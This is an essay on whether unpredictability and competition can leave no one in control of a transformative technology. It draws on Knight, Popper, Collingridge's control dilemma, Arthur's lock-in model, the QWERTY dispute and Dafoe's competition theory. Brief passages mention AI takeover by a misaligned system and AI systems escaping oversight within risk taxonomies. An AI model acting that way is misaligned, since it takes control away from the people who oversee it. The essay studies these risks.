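# Whether unpredictable social and economic change can leave no one in control of a transformative technology

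## What it means for no one to control a technology

A transformative technology is one that changes society about as much as farming or industrialisation did. Some writers on the long-term future fear that such a technology could lead a society into lasting conditions that nobody chose and nobody can correct, even without a villain, an accident or a machine that seizes power. Factory farming is a smaller example. Many people like to eat meat, and producers compete to sell it to them. Nobody chose the resulting system as a whole, and the researchers Cotton-Barratt and Douglas observe in *The Choice Transition* (2024) that many people find it morally repugnant.

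An unsteered outcome is a large social result that arose from many separate decisions and that no person or group chose. It need not be bad. Languages, for example, came about this way. The fear is of lasting bad outcomes as large in scale as industrialisation.

A society can end up with no one in control of a technology in two ways. People may fail to foresee where their decisions lead, or they may foresee it but fail to act together. These failures need different remedies. Better forecasts, for example, would not help fishing crews who already know that the fish stock is collapsing but who each expect the others to keep fishing.

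### Risk and deep uncertainty

A casino cannot predict where a roulette ball will land, but it knows the odds and makes a steady profit. The economist Frank Knight, writing in 1921, called this situation risk and distinguished it from true uncertainty. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) quotes a passage in which he says that the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases is known under risk but not under uncertainty. Nobody can form such a group when a situation is nearly unique. Transformative technologies are nearly unique, since only two cases, farming and industrialisation, define the class.

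*Uncertainty measures* (2021) illustrates the difference with a player who faces ten doors, each leading to a roulette wheel with different odds. Every wheel obeys the laws of probability, but the player does not know which wheel is behind which door, and so does not know the odds. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) cites Keynes's remark that there was no scientific basis for forming any probability about the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead.

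The harder situation is now called deep uncertainty. By the standard definition, which *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reproduces, deep uncertainty exists when experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the parts of a system affect one another, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible results. Two people could make the same forecast of how machines will affect paid work and still disagree about whether to welcome it.

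Definitions of deep uncertainty vary. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) uses the term for cases where people can list several plausible outcomes but cannot rank them by likelihood. For a technology without close precedent, the list probably has gaps, so the term is best used for cases where people either cannot list all the possible outcomes or cannot agree on their probabilities.

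None of this proves that control is impossible. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* warns against citing Knight as an authority for the view that nobody may use probabilities in such cases, and specialists in deep uncertainty hold that people can decide reasonably without settling the forecasts. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting the weather, by repeatedly measuring the temperature and correcting it. Unpredictability prevents control only when correction fails, so the argument needs an account of what correction involves.

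### Control as setting and achieving goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, since it would happen anyway, and winning a fair lottery isn't control because nobody can do it reliably. Individuals, companies, governments and even loose communities such as a scientific field can have control in this sense.

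A society loses control of a technology when it can no longer set goals for the technology's effects and reliably achieve them. Controlling a result does not require controlling each part; a shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes without directing each sheep. Under this definition, engineers could fully control every machine they build even though their society could no longer decide how those machines affected wages or elections.

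Chin and colleagues name four requirements, drawn largely from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation.

For a technology to be under control, someone has to be able to set goals and change them. A deadlocked parliament cannot set goals. An organisation that has paid a great deal for an AI system built around one aim may keep pursuing that aim after it has stopped making sense, because replacing the system would cost too much.

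Control also requires a working loop in which people or devices sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then sense again. Any of these steps can fail. Sensing fails when a bus company cuts routes based on data from its timetable app and overlooks elderly passengers who do not use the app. Intervention fails when a doctor chooses the right antibiotic but receives it too late. Timing is especially difficult with new technology if David Collingridge was right that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects.

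The third requirement is enough capacity to respond to whatever conditions arise, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater that is adequate in an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year will fail in any season. An office that can answer one request for information may be unable to answer a thousand. The capacity must also be usable. If a heater's owner caps its output to save fuel, the room stays cold, as it would with a weak heater. Chin and colleagues see the same problem in courts that face easily produced AI-generated evidence and in journals that receive more machine-written papers than their reviewers can check.

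Finally, control requires that the parts of a system not work against one another. In one case, two booksellers on Amazon used automatic pricing systems that reacted to each other and drove the price of a book above $23 million, at which it would not sell. Neither the sellers nor Amazon wanted this.

Nobody took over the book market in that case. With the deadlocked parliament, the bus company and the swamped office, too, somebody lost the ability to get a result and no rival gained it. Chin and colleagues point out that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it, and that several parties can lose control at once.

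Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer a group's goals from its behaviour, as when one says that mathematics aims at mathematical truth although no one ever set that aim. Applied to whole societies, this makes control too easy to find. If we infer from a society's factory farms that it wanted cheap meat, we will conclude that it got what it wanted. Avoiding this circularity requires separate evidence of what people wanted, such as what they said beforehand or what they came to regret. As Chin and colleagues insist, one also needs to say whose control is at issue and at what level, since a delivery company can lose a truck and still deliver the parcels.

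### Steering, and what shapes history without it

Steering is long-term control, meaning deliberate influence over the direction of change for decades or longer. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think that people are good at steering on small and medium scales, as with a building or a mass vaccination campaign, and poor at it on the largest. The modern world of nuclear weapons, social media and climate change does not look much like what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren.

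They give three reasons: people understand little about how their actions affect the distant future, many care mostly about the near term, and people find it hard to work together. A group powerful enough to steer would therefore need foresight about new social forces as they emerge, concern for long-run consequences, and enough coordination to act on both. With foresight alone, it would be in the same position as the fishing crews.

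Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that where no one is steering, other forces shape what happens. People once chose some of these forces but can no longer easily change them, such as legal frameworks, political institutions and corporations, which still operate in circumstances their founders never imagined. Others emerge from large-scale interaction without anyone choosing them, such as markets, arms races and the spread of ideas that spread easily. Nature sets further limits: people must eat, other planets are far away, and physics has so far allowed cheap solar panels but not cheap fusion. These forces combine, and they also affect which options people consider possible.

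The barriers are a matter of degree. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas list real attempts to shape the long run, including the US constitution, the abolition of slavery, the United Nations and the internet. Some largely succeeded, but they say all had important consequences that nobody expected. They also say that neither the number of supporters nor the competence of the organisers seems to explain well which projects succeeded. They do not test this impression, which comes from a list of famous cases, so it can support only the modest conclusion that shaping the long run is possible but unreliable.

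The two authors expect that some agent or coalition will probably become able to steer well enough to decide which new forces take hold. They call this shift the Choice Transition. A reader who replied to the essay thought they had understated the difficulty. The reader argued that most of the older forces are forms of competition, so permanent steering would mean controlling all competition, along every dimension, forever, including competition within the steering group.

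### Three claims under one phrase

People who say that society is "losing control" of technology may mean that society is losing control it once had, failing to gain control it never had, or losing the chance ever to gain control. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

The engineer Edward A. Lee argues in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) that people are not losing control of technology, because they never had it. He asks who "we" are, and finds the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything absurd. He also doubts that designers have as much control as others think. He sees software engineers as closer to agents of mutation in an evolutionary process, since their tools and existing programs shape most of what they make, and users decide what survives. He cites the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that the sea in a sense designs the boats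 in Brittany, because fishermen copy the ones that come back.

Lee's objection seriously weakens the claim that humanity is losing control it once had over the course of history. Chin and colleagues reply that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat", but they also say it has no defined locus of authority and no deliberately designed control loop, which is hard to reconcile with that reply. Their best evidence concerns a narrower kind of control. Scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. This was a complete control loop on a planetary scale, but only for one effect of one family of products. So a society can have control over particular effects and can lose it. Lee's objection rules out only the loss of general control, which nobody ever had.

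The claim that society is failing to gain control still stands, and Lee's essay argues for it. The claim alone is hardly alarming, since people have lived with change that no one steered throughout history. It becomes alarming if new technologies are making such change more harmful.

The claim about losing the chance also survives, because a person can lose an opportunity without ever having taken it. Lee thinks that people can still nudge technological change through law and education, much as a supertanker can be nudged onto a new course, so on his view a society that could no longer do this would be worse off. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas consider whether AI might bring this about, if businesses run by AI competed so hard that nobody who pursued anything besides efficiency and growth could keep any influence. They are inclined to doubt that this would end steering permanently, since the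 systems would presumably still serve people who could make agreements, but they allow that it might if too many systems escaped oversight. So far, then, the gravest of the three claims rests on a mechanism that its own proponents present only as a possibility. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, have developed it further.

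### Misuse, accidents and takeover

Most work on the dangers of AI concerns other routes to harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at Google DeepMind, sorts these routes by what drives them. In misuse, a person tells an AI system to do harm, as when a hacker uses one to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, which includes the popular scenario of an AI takeover. In a mistake, the system does not know that it is causing harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

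Shah and colleagues define structural risk as harm that arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that correcting one person's conduct, one system's alignment or the safety controls around that system would not have prevented. Stopping a hacker stops the attack, but if one farmer gives up intensive sheds, customers buy from another farmer. The risk categories overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and a race between companies could easily lead one of them to release a misaligned system. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical programme because these risks often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply.

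Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. In the sudden kind, the actions of a single capable AI system lead directly to catastrophe. He compares this to the 1973 military coup in Chile. The gradual kind is unintended and arises from feedback between many agents. He compares this to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off US share values. The crash shows automated systems producing a result that nobody wanted, but it is an imperfect parallel because prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, whereas people fear that a gradual loss of control would not reverse itself.

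### Four tests

Four questions help to tell whether a given case supports the fear:

1. Did people foresee the main effects?
2. Did anyone who was able to change course choose them?
3. Could a feasible actor have changed them?
4. Did they last after people came to regret them?

The answer to the first question separates the two causes. If nobody foresaw the effects, foresight failed. If people foresaw them and they happened anyway, though nobody in a position to choose had chosen them, the more likely cause is a failure of coordination. If the answer to the second question is yes, somebody was steering, so the case doesn't count as one where no one was in control, however badly things turned out. The third question is whether a government, company or coalition that existed, or could realistically have formed, could have controlled the technology with the means of its time. If so, control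 was available and nobody used it. The fourth question is whether the result is locked in, meaning that it persists for a very long time because leaving it is impossible or too difficult. The full fear requires a no to the second and third questions and a yes to the fourth.

The $23 million book fails on the third question because either seller could have reset the price. Ozone depletion also fails on that question, though stopping it took much more effort. Chin dates the scientific warning to 1974 and the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals, to 1987. Factory farming is harder to classify. A legislature could ban the practices within its borders, which suggests that someone could feasibly intervene, but a ban might only move production abroad. The fourth question can't be answered without specifying whose regret counts, since the people who find the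 system repugnant are not always the people who buy from it.

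## Why effects are hard to foresee and later hard to change

Whether people can control a technology depends a good deal on when they learn of its effects. They may learn of an effect only after the technology has spread, and by then they may be unwilling to do what it would take to change it.

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave an early account of why people fail to foresee the effects of their actions. One reason is ignorance. Some results depend on too many interacting circumstances for anyone to work out, and working out others takes time that people would rather use for other things. People also make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. Some want an immediate result so badly that they don't consider later effects. Others don't consider them because they think an action is right whatever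 its consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic. Believers worked hard and lived frugally out of duty, grew rich, and became less frugal as a result. A public prediction can also change what it predicts. Merton thought that Marx's forecast of growing misery had encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the trend Marx described.

Only some items on this list suggest that foresight is impossible. When a company ignores side effects because it wants this year's sales, the problem is motive, and a regulator might fix that. Effects that nobody could work out, or that depend on discoveries nobody has made yet, are a harder problem.

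### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that undiscovered knowledge makes the course of history unpredictable as a matter of logic. His target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to find laws of historical development, such as Marx's. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps, which in simpler words are:

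1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. Nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism needs such a theory, so it fails.

McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus reasoned from the science of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births.

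The argument depends on the second step, which Popper defends by saying that anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, a critic replies that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody can have it now, but the definition does not show that there will be any. Similarly, a professor who tells students that they cannot know the answers they don't know has not shown that the exam contains any questions they can't answer. The critic also mentions a milder objection, that some people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build a set.

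This reply refutes the claim to have a logical proof, but the critic still accepts the weaker claim that discoveries have often surprised people and probably will again. This weaker claim is an ordinary inference from experience, and it is a sufficient basis for the fear of uncontrolled technology.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but no society is like that. Governments often need only conditional predictions. They can act on the knowledge that a fuel additive will make people ill without knowing what the world will look like in fifty years. Popper also held that because policies have effects nobody can foresee, citizens must be free to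 criticise them and governments must be able to abandon them. His argument is therefore much stronger against grand designs for the future than against keeping control by correcting policies that go wrong.

The difficulty of foreseeing effects is also a reason to doubt confident pessimism. Anyone who predicts that a society will never regain control of a technology is predicting that nobody will ever find a way to do it. Malthus made a similar prediction about food.

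### Why technological revolutions are harder still

In *Technological revolutions*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2007) gives three reasons why such a revolution is hard to judge at its start. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, the role of human choice in bringing it about is unclear, and it changes culture and perhaps human nature as well as material conditions.

Effects are hard to predict partly because the causal chains are long. *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), a short précis on the same theme, includes the example of Gutenberg's press, which helped to fuel the Reformation and the scientific revolution. A few centuries later, printers used an improved version of it to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*. An observer in 1450 might have foreseen cheaper Bibles, but probably not these later effects. The précis lists effects that people might overlook, such as changes in culture,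 the balance of power, population and people's preferences. It gives particular weight to the further technologies that a new one makes possible, which are the effects Popper's argument applies to.

Several groups often work towards the same technology. If one laboratory gives up, another may develop it a year later, which makes it hard to say what difference the first laboratory's decision made.

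A technology that changes culture can change what people want, which makes it harder to judge its results by whether people regret them. People may be content with an outcome that would have appalled their great-grandparents. Their contentment might mean that the outcome was good, or only that their standards had changed.

### The control dilemma

So far the arguments concern knowledge. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, joined them to a claim about the cost of acting late. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, points out that Collingridge called this a dilemma but never laid it out as one, and reconstructs it. With its assumptions made explicit, it runs roughly as follows:

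1. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology.
2. Early on, people can change the technology easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so.
3. Later, people know the effects, but change has become expensive and slow.
4. Every technology is either at the early stage or at the late one.
5. So people never have the knowledge and an affordable means of acting on it at the same time.

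Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have anticipated the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time he wrote, the problems were obvious and change was difficult. The premise that effects are hard to foresee early is plausible because, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, early designs are still changing, and their effects appear only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into social and economic life.

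The dilemma alone gives no reason to expect that a bad outcome will be permanent. Its conclusion can be no stronger than the third premise, which is that change becomes expensive and slow, and such change is still possible. Collingridge wrote that control was difficult and "not rarely impossible", which leaves many cases where it is only difficult.

Croy rejects the fourth premise because he thinks that many technologies, perhaps most, are at a stage where people can predict some effects with some reliability. People in 1990 could not foresee everything about the electric car, but they could foresee far more than anyone could about cars in 1908. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, made a similar point in a lecture that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summarised in *Miles Brundage Gives Online Lecture on Artificial General Intelligence*. He described a "sweet spot" in mid-development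 when people can foresee social consequences and still influence the technology, and for that reason he recommended monitoring AI continuously. Technologies will differ in whether they have such a period and whether it lasts long enough to use.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. Collingridge treated innovation as a linear path from science to the market, although real innovation has feedback loops, and he was vague about where "early" ends and "late" begins. He also considered only factual knowledge of consequences, and assumed that control came from outsiders such as politicians, though researchers and other insiders also shape a technology. Liebert and Schmidt argue that practical purposes now drive even basic research, so people can debate those purposes while research programmes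 are still being planned. This creates more chances for early influence. But people in 1908 already knew what cars were for, and knowing a technology's purpose does little to help anyone foresee its side effects.

A lack of knowledge may not always be the obstacle to controlling a technology. Schippl (2024), in *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles*, asks whether self-driving vehicles are hard to govern because of the Collingridge dilemma or because people have not agreed on aims. A government that has not decided what it wants from these vehicles would gain little from a better forecast. Knowledge can also exist but fail to reach the people who need it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recall that one leading authority dominated research on environmental lead in the 1930s, and that his findings led to a mistaken threshold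 for safe exposure. The way people organised expertise added to any delay caused by the difficulty of seeing lead's effects.

### Making mistakes cheap to correct

In response to the dilemma, Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they could correct. He thought attempts to predict better would fail. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and costs little to fix. Liebert and Schmidt note that the dilemma might instead seem to support technological determinism, the view that technology develops partly by its own logic and strongly shapes society.

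Collingridge advised building many small power stations rather than a few giant ones, because this leaves more options open. He was wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and their own special infrastructure, and studied several, including nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. He also described how forecasts can make a system more rigid. Electricity planners expect demand to grow and build extra capacity to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows as forecast, and the planners conclude that they were right to build.

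A worked example shows what correction is worth. Suppose that a technology has a 0.7 chance of being benign, in which case it is worth 40, and a 0.3 chance of being harmful, in which case it is worth −100. A society that deploys it irreversibly can expect

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × (−100) = −2,

so it would do better to leave the technology alone, which is worth 0. Now suppose that if harm appears, people can end it at a total cost of 20, counting both the damage done before they act and the expense of acting. The expected value becomes 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 20 = 22. At a total cost of 90 it is only 1.

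A perfect forecast would let the society deploy the technology only when it was benign, which would be worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 points. Easy correction achieves 22 of those 28 points without any forecast.

The calculations so far use a known probability of harm, but under deep uncertainty people do not know it. The table therefore also gives the highest probability of harm at which deployment is still better than doing nothing.

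| If the technology proves harmful | Expected value at a 0.3 chance of harm | Deployment is worthwhile below this chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can end the harm | −2 | 29% |
| People can end it at a total cost of 90 | 1 | 31% |
| People can end it at a total cost of 20 | 22 | 67% |

Two experts who put the risk at 10 per cent and 60 per cent can both agree to go ahead if mistakes will be easy to correct, but if correction will be impossible or very difficult, the decision depends on which estimate is accepted.

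Croy makes a good objection that nobody can know the cost of correction in advance either. If people in 1908 could not anticipate air pollution, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Flexibility also costs money, and a developer who doesn't know how bad the mistakes will be can't know how much flexibility to buy. Where speed matters, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible approach may be more reasonable. Collingridge answered that people can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will fare in the world. That seems right for comparisons, since a planner can see that a reactor takes longer to build and replace than a small turbine. But the planner still can't work out from this how much extra to pay for the turbine. Croy more modestly proposes that the options under development always include some that are easy to correct.

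Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how weaker groups could make their objections count against powerful ones. They add that his preference for small steps fits poorly with problems such as climate change that seem to demand large, rapid ones. In the worked example, somebody also has to notice the harm and agree to pay the 20. A society may contain many people who would gain from a correction but nobody both able and willing to make it.

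### How a technology becomes entrenched

In practice, the cost of correction can rise as a technology ages. It might be 20 in the first year and 90 in the twentieth. If the harm costs 100 and correction comes to cost more than that, a society that regrets the technology may sensibly keep it. The cost rises because other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this process entrenchment.

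An urn game named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how an outcome can be unpredictable at first and hard to shift later. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls out of four. In general, after *n* draws, each possible number of red balls, from 1 to *n* + 1, has probability 1/(*n* + 1). Nobody can therefore predict at the start whether red will end up with 5 per cent of the urn or 95 per cent.

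Yet red's share does settle, because later draws move it less. The first draw moves it from a half to either a third or two-thirds, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If red has 70 per cent after a thousand draws, its long-run share has about a 95 per cent chance of lying between 67 and 73 per cent.

The economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models how chance could decide which of two competing technologies takes over a market. "Increasing returns" means that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it, as cars did when filling stations spread. In Arthur's model, half of the users prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. For illustration, suppose that each user gets 10 from the technology they prefer or 7 from the other,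 plus 1 for every earlier user of the one they choose. While the two are nearly level, everyone picks their favourite. Once either technology happens to lead by four users, even people who prefer the other get more from the leader, so everyone who arrives afterwards chooses it. One technology reaches that lead after sixteen users on average, and A and B are equally likely to do so.

The urn can settle at any mixture of colours, and black can always still be drawn, whereas in Arthur's model all later users end up with the same technology. Draws from the urn are also pure chance, while Arthur's users choose what is best for them, so chance enters only through the order in which they arrive.

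The model also shows why acting late is expensive. When A leads by 10, a user who prefers B needs a subsidy of more than 7 to choose it. When A leads by 100, the subsidy has to be more than 97. The winner is not always the better technology. Arthur gave an example in which A is worth more to the first users but B would improve faster with use. Each newcomer sensibly picks A, so B never gets the users who would have made it superior.

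The unpredictability in this model comes from small events, such as who happened to buy first, that no observer could have known in advance. Popper's comes from new discoveries, which nobody in this model makes. An observer could still have predicted that one of the two would take over, but not which one.

### The dispute over harmful lock-in

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of a bad technology that became dominant. The economic historian Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that early accidents made it the standard and that it survived, although the Dvorak layout was faster, because typists had learned it and employers had bought it.

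*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, found the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard weak. Much of the case rested on a wartime US Navy study with poor controls, in which August Dvorak may have been involved. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak.

Liebowitz and Margolis objected more broadly, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), that economists had treated three different situations as one. In the first, early events decide which of two equally good options wins, and nobody loses. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know and regret the choice when they learn more. The market has failed only in the third, where people knew of something better and could have had it at an acceptable cost, but still did not get it. Liebowitz and Margolis thought this was rare, because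 somebody can make money by arranging a switch that is worth more than it costs. For instance, the owner of a better machine might rent it out cheaply until it caught on.

In *Path Dependence, Its Critics and the Quest for "Historical Economics"* (2001), David replied that path dependence describes how a process unfolds, and that an outcome can depend on its history whether or not it is inefficient. He also took more seriously the choices that people regret once they know more. He suggested, much as Collingridge had, that governments could sometimes try to keep markets from settling on one option before enough information was available.

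Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about keyboards, but their point about profit is weaker where the harm falls on people outside the transaction. A typist will pay for a keyboard that saves time, but people who breathe exhaust fumes cannot easily organize to pay drivers to change their cars, and people not yet born cannot pay at all. People have also lost control if they can no longer reverse a choice they made sensibly and later regretted, even though such a choice may not count as a market failure.

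### From surprise to lasting harm

Together, these arguments make it likely that a transformative technology will have important unforeseen effects, but they do not show that those effects will be bad. Merton warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are always undesirable. Printing, for example, contributed to the scientific revolution, which few people would call harmful. Unforeseen effects may still tend to be harmful, because developers look hard for a technology's benefits and leave others to discover its harms. But this claim about developers' behavior would need its own evidence.

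The case that such effects are permanent is weaker. The simple version of Arthur's model includes only two technologies, but in reality newer products regularly displace dominant ones. Typists, for example, gave up the typewriter even though they never switched from QWERTY to Dvorak. Anyone arguing that a harmful outcome would last has to explain why the people who could pay to end it would keep declining to, even after they understood the harm. One possible explanation is competitive pressure, which pushes people to adopt whatever gives their rivals an advantage.

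## Why competition can produce results that no participant wants

The economist Robin Hanson has given dozens of talks about his book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by software copies of human brains. Listeners often told him that this future could not happen because most people would not want it. In *No One Rules The World*, Hanson writes that these listeners think of social outcomes as a weighted average of individual desires. When he asks what would make outcomes match that average, they most often say that people would revolt. He replies that revolutions are rare, that many have failed, and that majorities already dislike many features of today's world.

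Hanson himself thinks coordination is hard. People act locally for local ends, and most of them may dislike the combined result. To prevent it they would need large organisations, which are expensive and often out of control themselves. Hanson adds that new technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, whatever the rest of the world thought. This claim is hard to test, because if a technology never appeared, anyone can say that nobody wanted it enough.

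### A game with ten players

Ten players each decide whether to adopt a technology. Adopting it raises the adopter's payoff by 3 and lowers each other player's payoff by 1. Everyone knows these numbers, so everyone can foresee the effects of adoption.

If *k* of the others adopt, a player gets 3 − *k* by adopting and −*k* by refraining. Adopting is better by 3 whatever the others do, so all ten players adopt and each gets 3 − 9 = −6. If they had all refrained, each would have gotten 0. All ten prefer 0 to −6, so anyone who predicted the outcome by averaging their desires would wrongly expect them all to refrain.

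Now suppose that an authority fines every adopter 4.

| Other players who adopt | Payoff from refraining | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from adopting with a fine of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | −6 |
| 9 | −9 | −6 | −10 |

With the fine, refraining is always better than adopting by 1, so nobody adopts, everybody gets 0, and nobody pays the fine. Any fine above 3 deters everyone if adopters are certain to pay it. If inspectors catch only one adopter in four, the fine has to be above 12.

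Getting an enforcer is difficult because someone has to detect adoption, have the power to punish it, and pay for both. Moving from universal adoption to universal restraint is worth 60 to the group, so an inspectorate that achieved this would be worth funding at any cost below 60, but each player would rather the other nine paid for it.

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a blog post by Scott Alexander, tells a story with the same structure. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Waste from each unfiltered farm costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. If one owner switches off his filter, he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Others copy him, and once more than 300 filters are off, even the farms without filters earn less than the $700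 they earned when everyone ran one. The owners then sign a pact to run their filters, but one man stays out and earns $999, and the pact breaks down.

A pact can benefit its members even if some players stay out. If five of the ten players bind themselves to refrain and the other five adopt, each member of the pact gets −5, which is slightly better than the −6 each would get if all ten adopted. The outsiders each get 3 − 4 = −1, so every player would rather be outside the pact.

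A government can impose the fine within its own country, but rival great powers have no higher authority to make and enforce laws, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe explains in *AI Governance*, an overview written for an Oxford handbook. To restrain one another, they have to agree on which actions are too dangerous, find a way to check compliance, and find sanctions strong enough to secure it. Checking is difficult because an inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal military secrets to it.

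### Competition between societies

A society that refuses a useful technology may not survive, whereas a player who refrains in the game only loses 3. In 2015 Dafoe based a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism on this risk. As he told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in a 2025 interview, a new technology opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore the technology at first, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

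Dafoe describes competition as selection at several levels. A few people deciding what to build this week can mostly follow their own ideas. If they want their way of living to spread, they have to compete economically for resources. Over centuries they will probably also face a hostile neighbour. A society that survives both kinds of competition may still fail if it ruins its environment.

Dafoe's theory is a form of technological determinism in which people make all the decisions, but their rivals' decisions limit which ones are viable. Earlier writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner sometimes wrote as though technology had a will of its own. Other forms of determinism make more modest claims. "Technological momentum" is much the same idea as entrenchment, as with American cities built around the car. "Technological politics" means building political aims into physical things,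 such as the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, gathered gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says that the country lost the technology. This is probably too strong, since some Japanese workshops went on making matchlocks, but Japan fell far behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

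Competition eventually overrode Japan's choice, but the choice lasted for two centuries. The sea protected Japan, and a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less time. Dafoe picked the case because the effect of competition is unusually easy to isolate in it. In most countries, people worry about rivals long before any warships arrive and also copy neighbours they admire, so it is difficult to tell whether pressure or admiration led to a change.

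He gives a milder example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long kept small, local electricity systems, which suited its tradition of local government, until the cost became excessive and the pressure of war helped push it towards a national grid. Collingridge recommended roughly this kind of small power station. A society can value the flexibility of such systems and still give it up when competing with rivals that do not pay for it.

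### How the answer depends on scale

Dafoe noticed that scholars who study technology close up, through interviews and records of meetings, tend to find that people's ideas and decisions shaped it, while those who study it over centuries tend to find patterns that nobody decided on. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. In his analogy, scientists who find that wind or thrown rocks make ripples would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who reports that the water rises and falls with the moon.

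Weak competitive pressure can decide an outcome if it lasts long enough, even though people at any one time may hardly feel it. Suppose that two ways of organising a society each begin with half of the world's wealth, and that one grows 1 per cent a year faster than the other. After ten years the faster one has only 52.5 per cent of the total, but after a hundred years it has 73 per cent, and after five hundred it has more than 99 per cent. This assumes that the slower society never copies the faster one and that nobody intervenes, and five centuries is a long time for either assumption to hold.

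The theory is also hard to test because people anticipate competition, much as aircraft designers use wind tunnels to avoid learning from crashes. A government may adopt a weapon because it imagines losing a war that never happens. Dafoe concedes that an observer could just as well attribute the decision to an ideology of military greatness. If every adoption counts as a response to real or imagined rivals, no adoption could count against the theory. Better evidence would come from cases like Japan, where a society resisted the pressure and researchers can see what followed.

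In the 2025 interview Dafoe also argued that a social system can "push back" against people's efforts, so history is not simply the sum of those efforts. If one company stops selling a product, for example, its rivals have a reason to make more. Effort in one direction may then achieve little, although in other circumstances the system amplifies it. His evidence includes Moore's law, the steady exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip, and the economies of Germany and Japan, which returned to their pre-war growth paths within about a decade of the Second World War.

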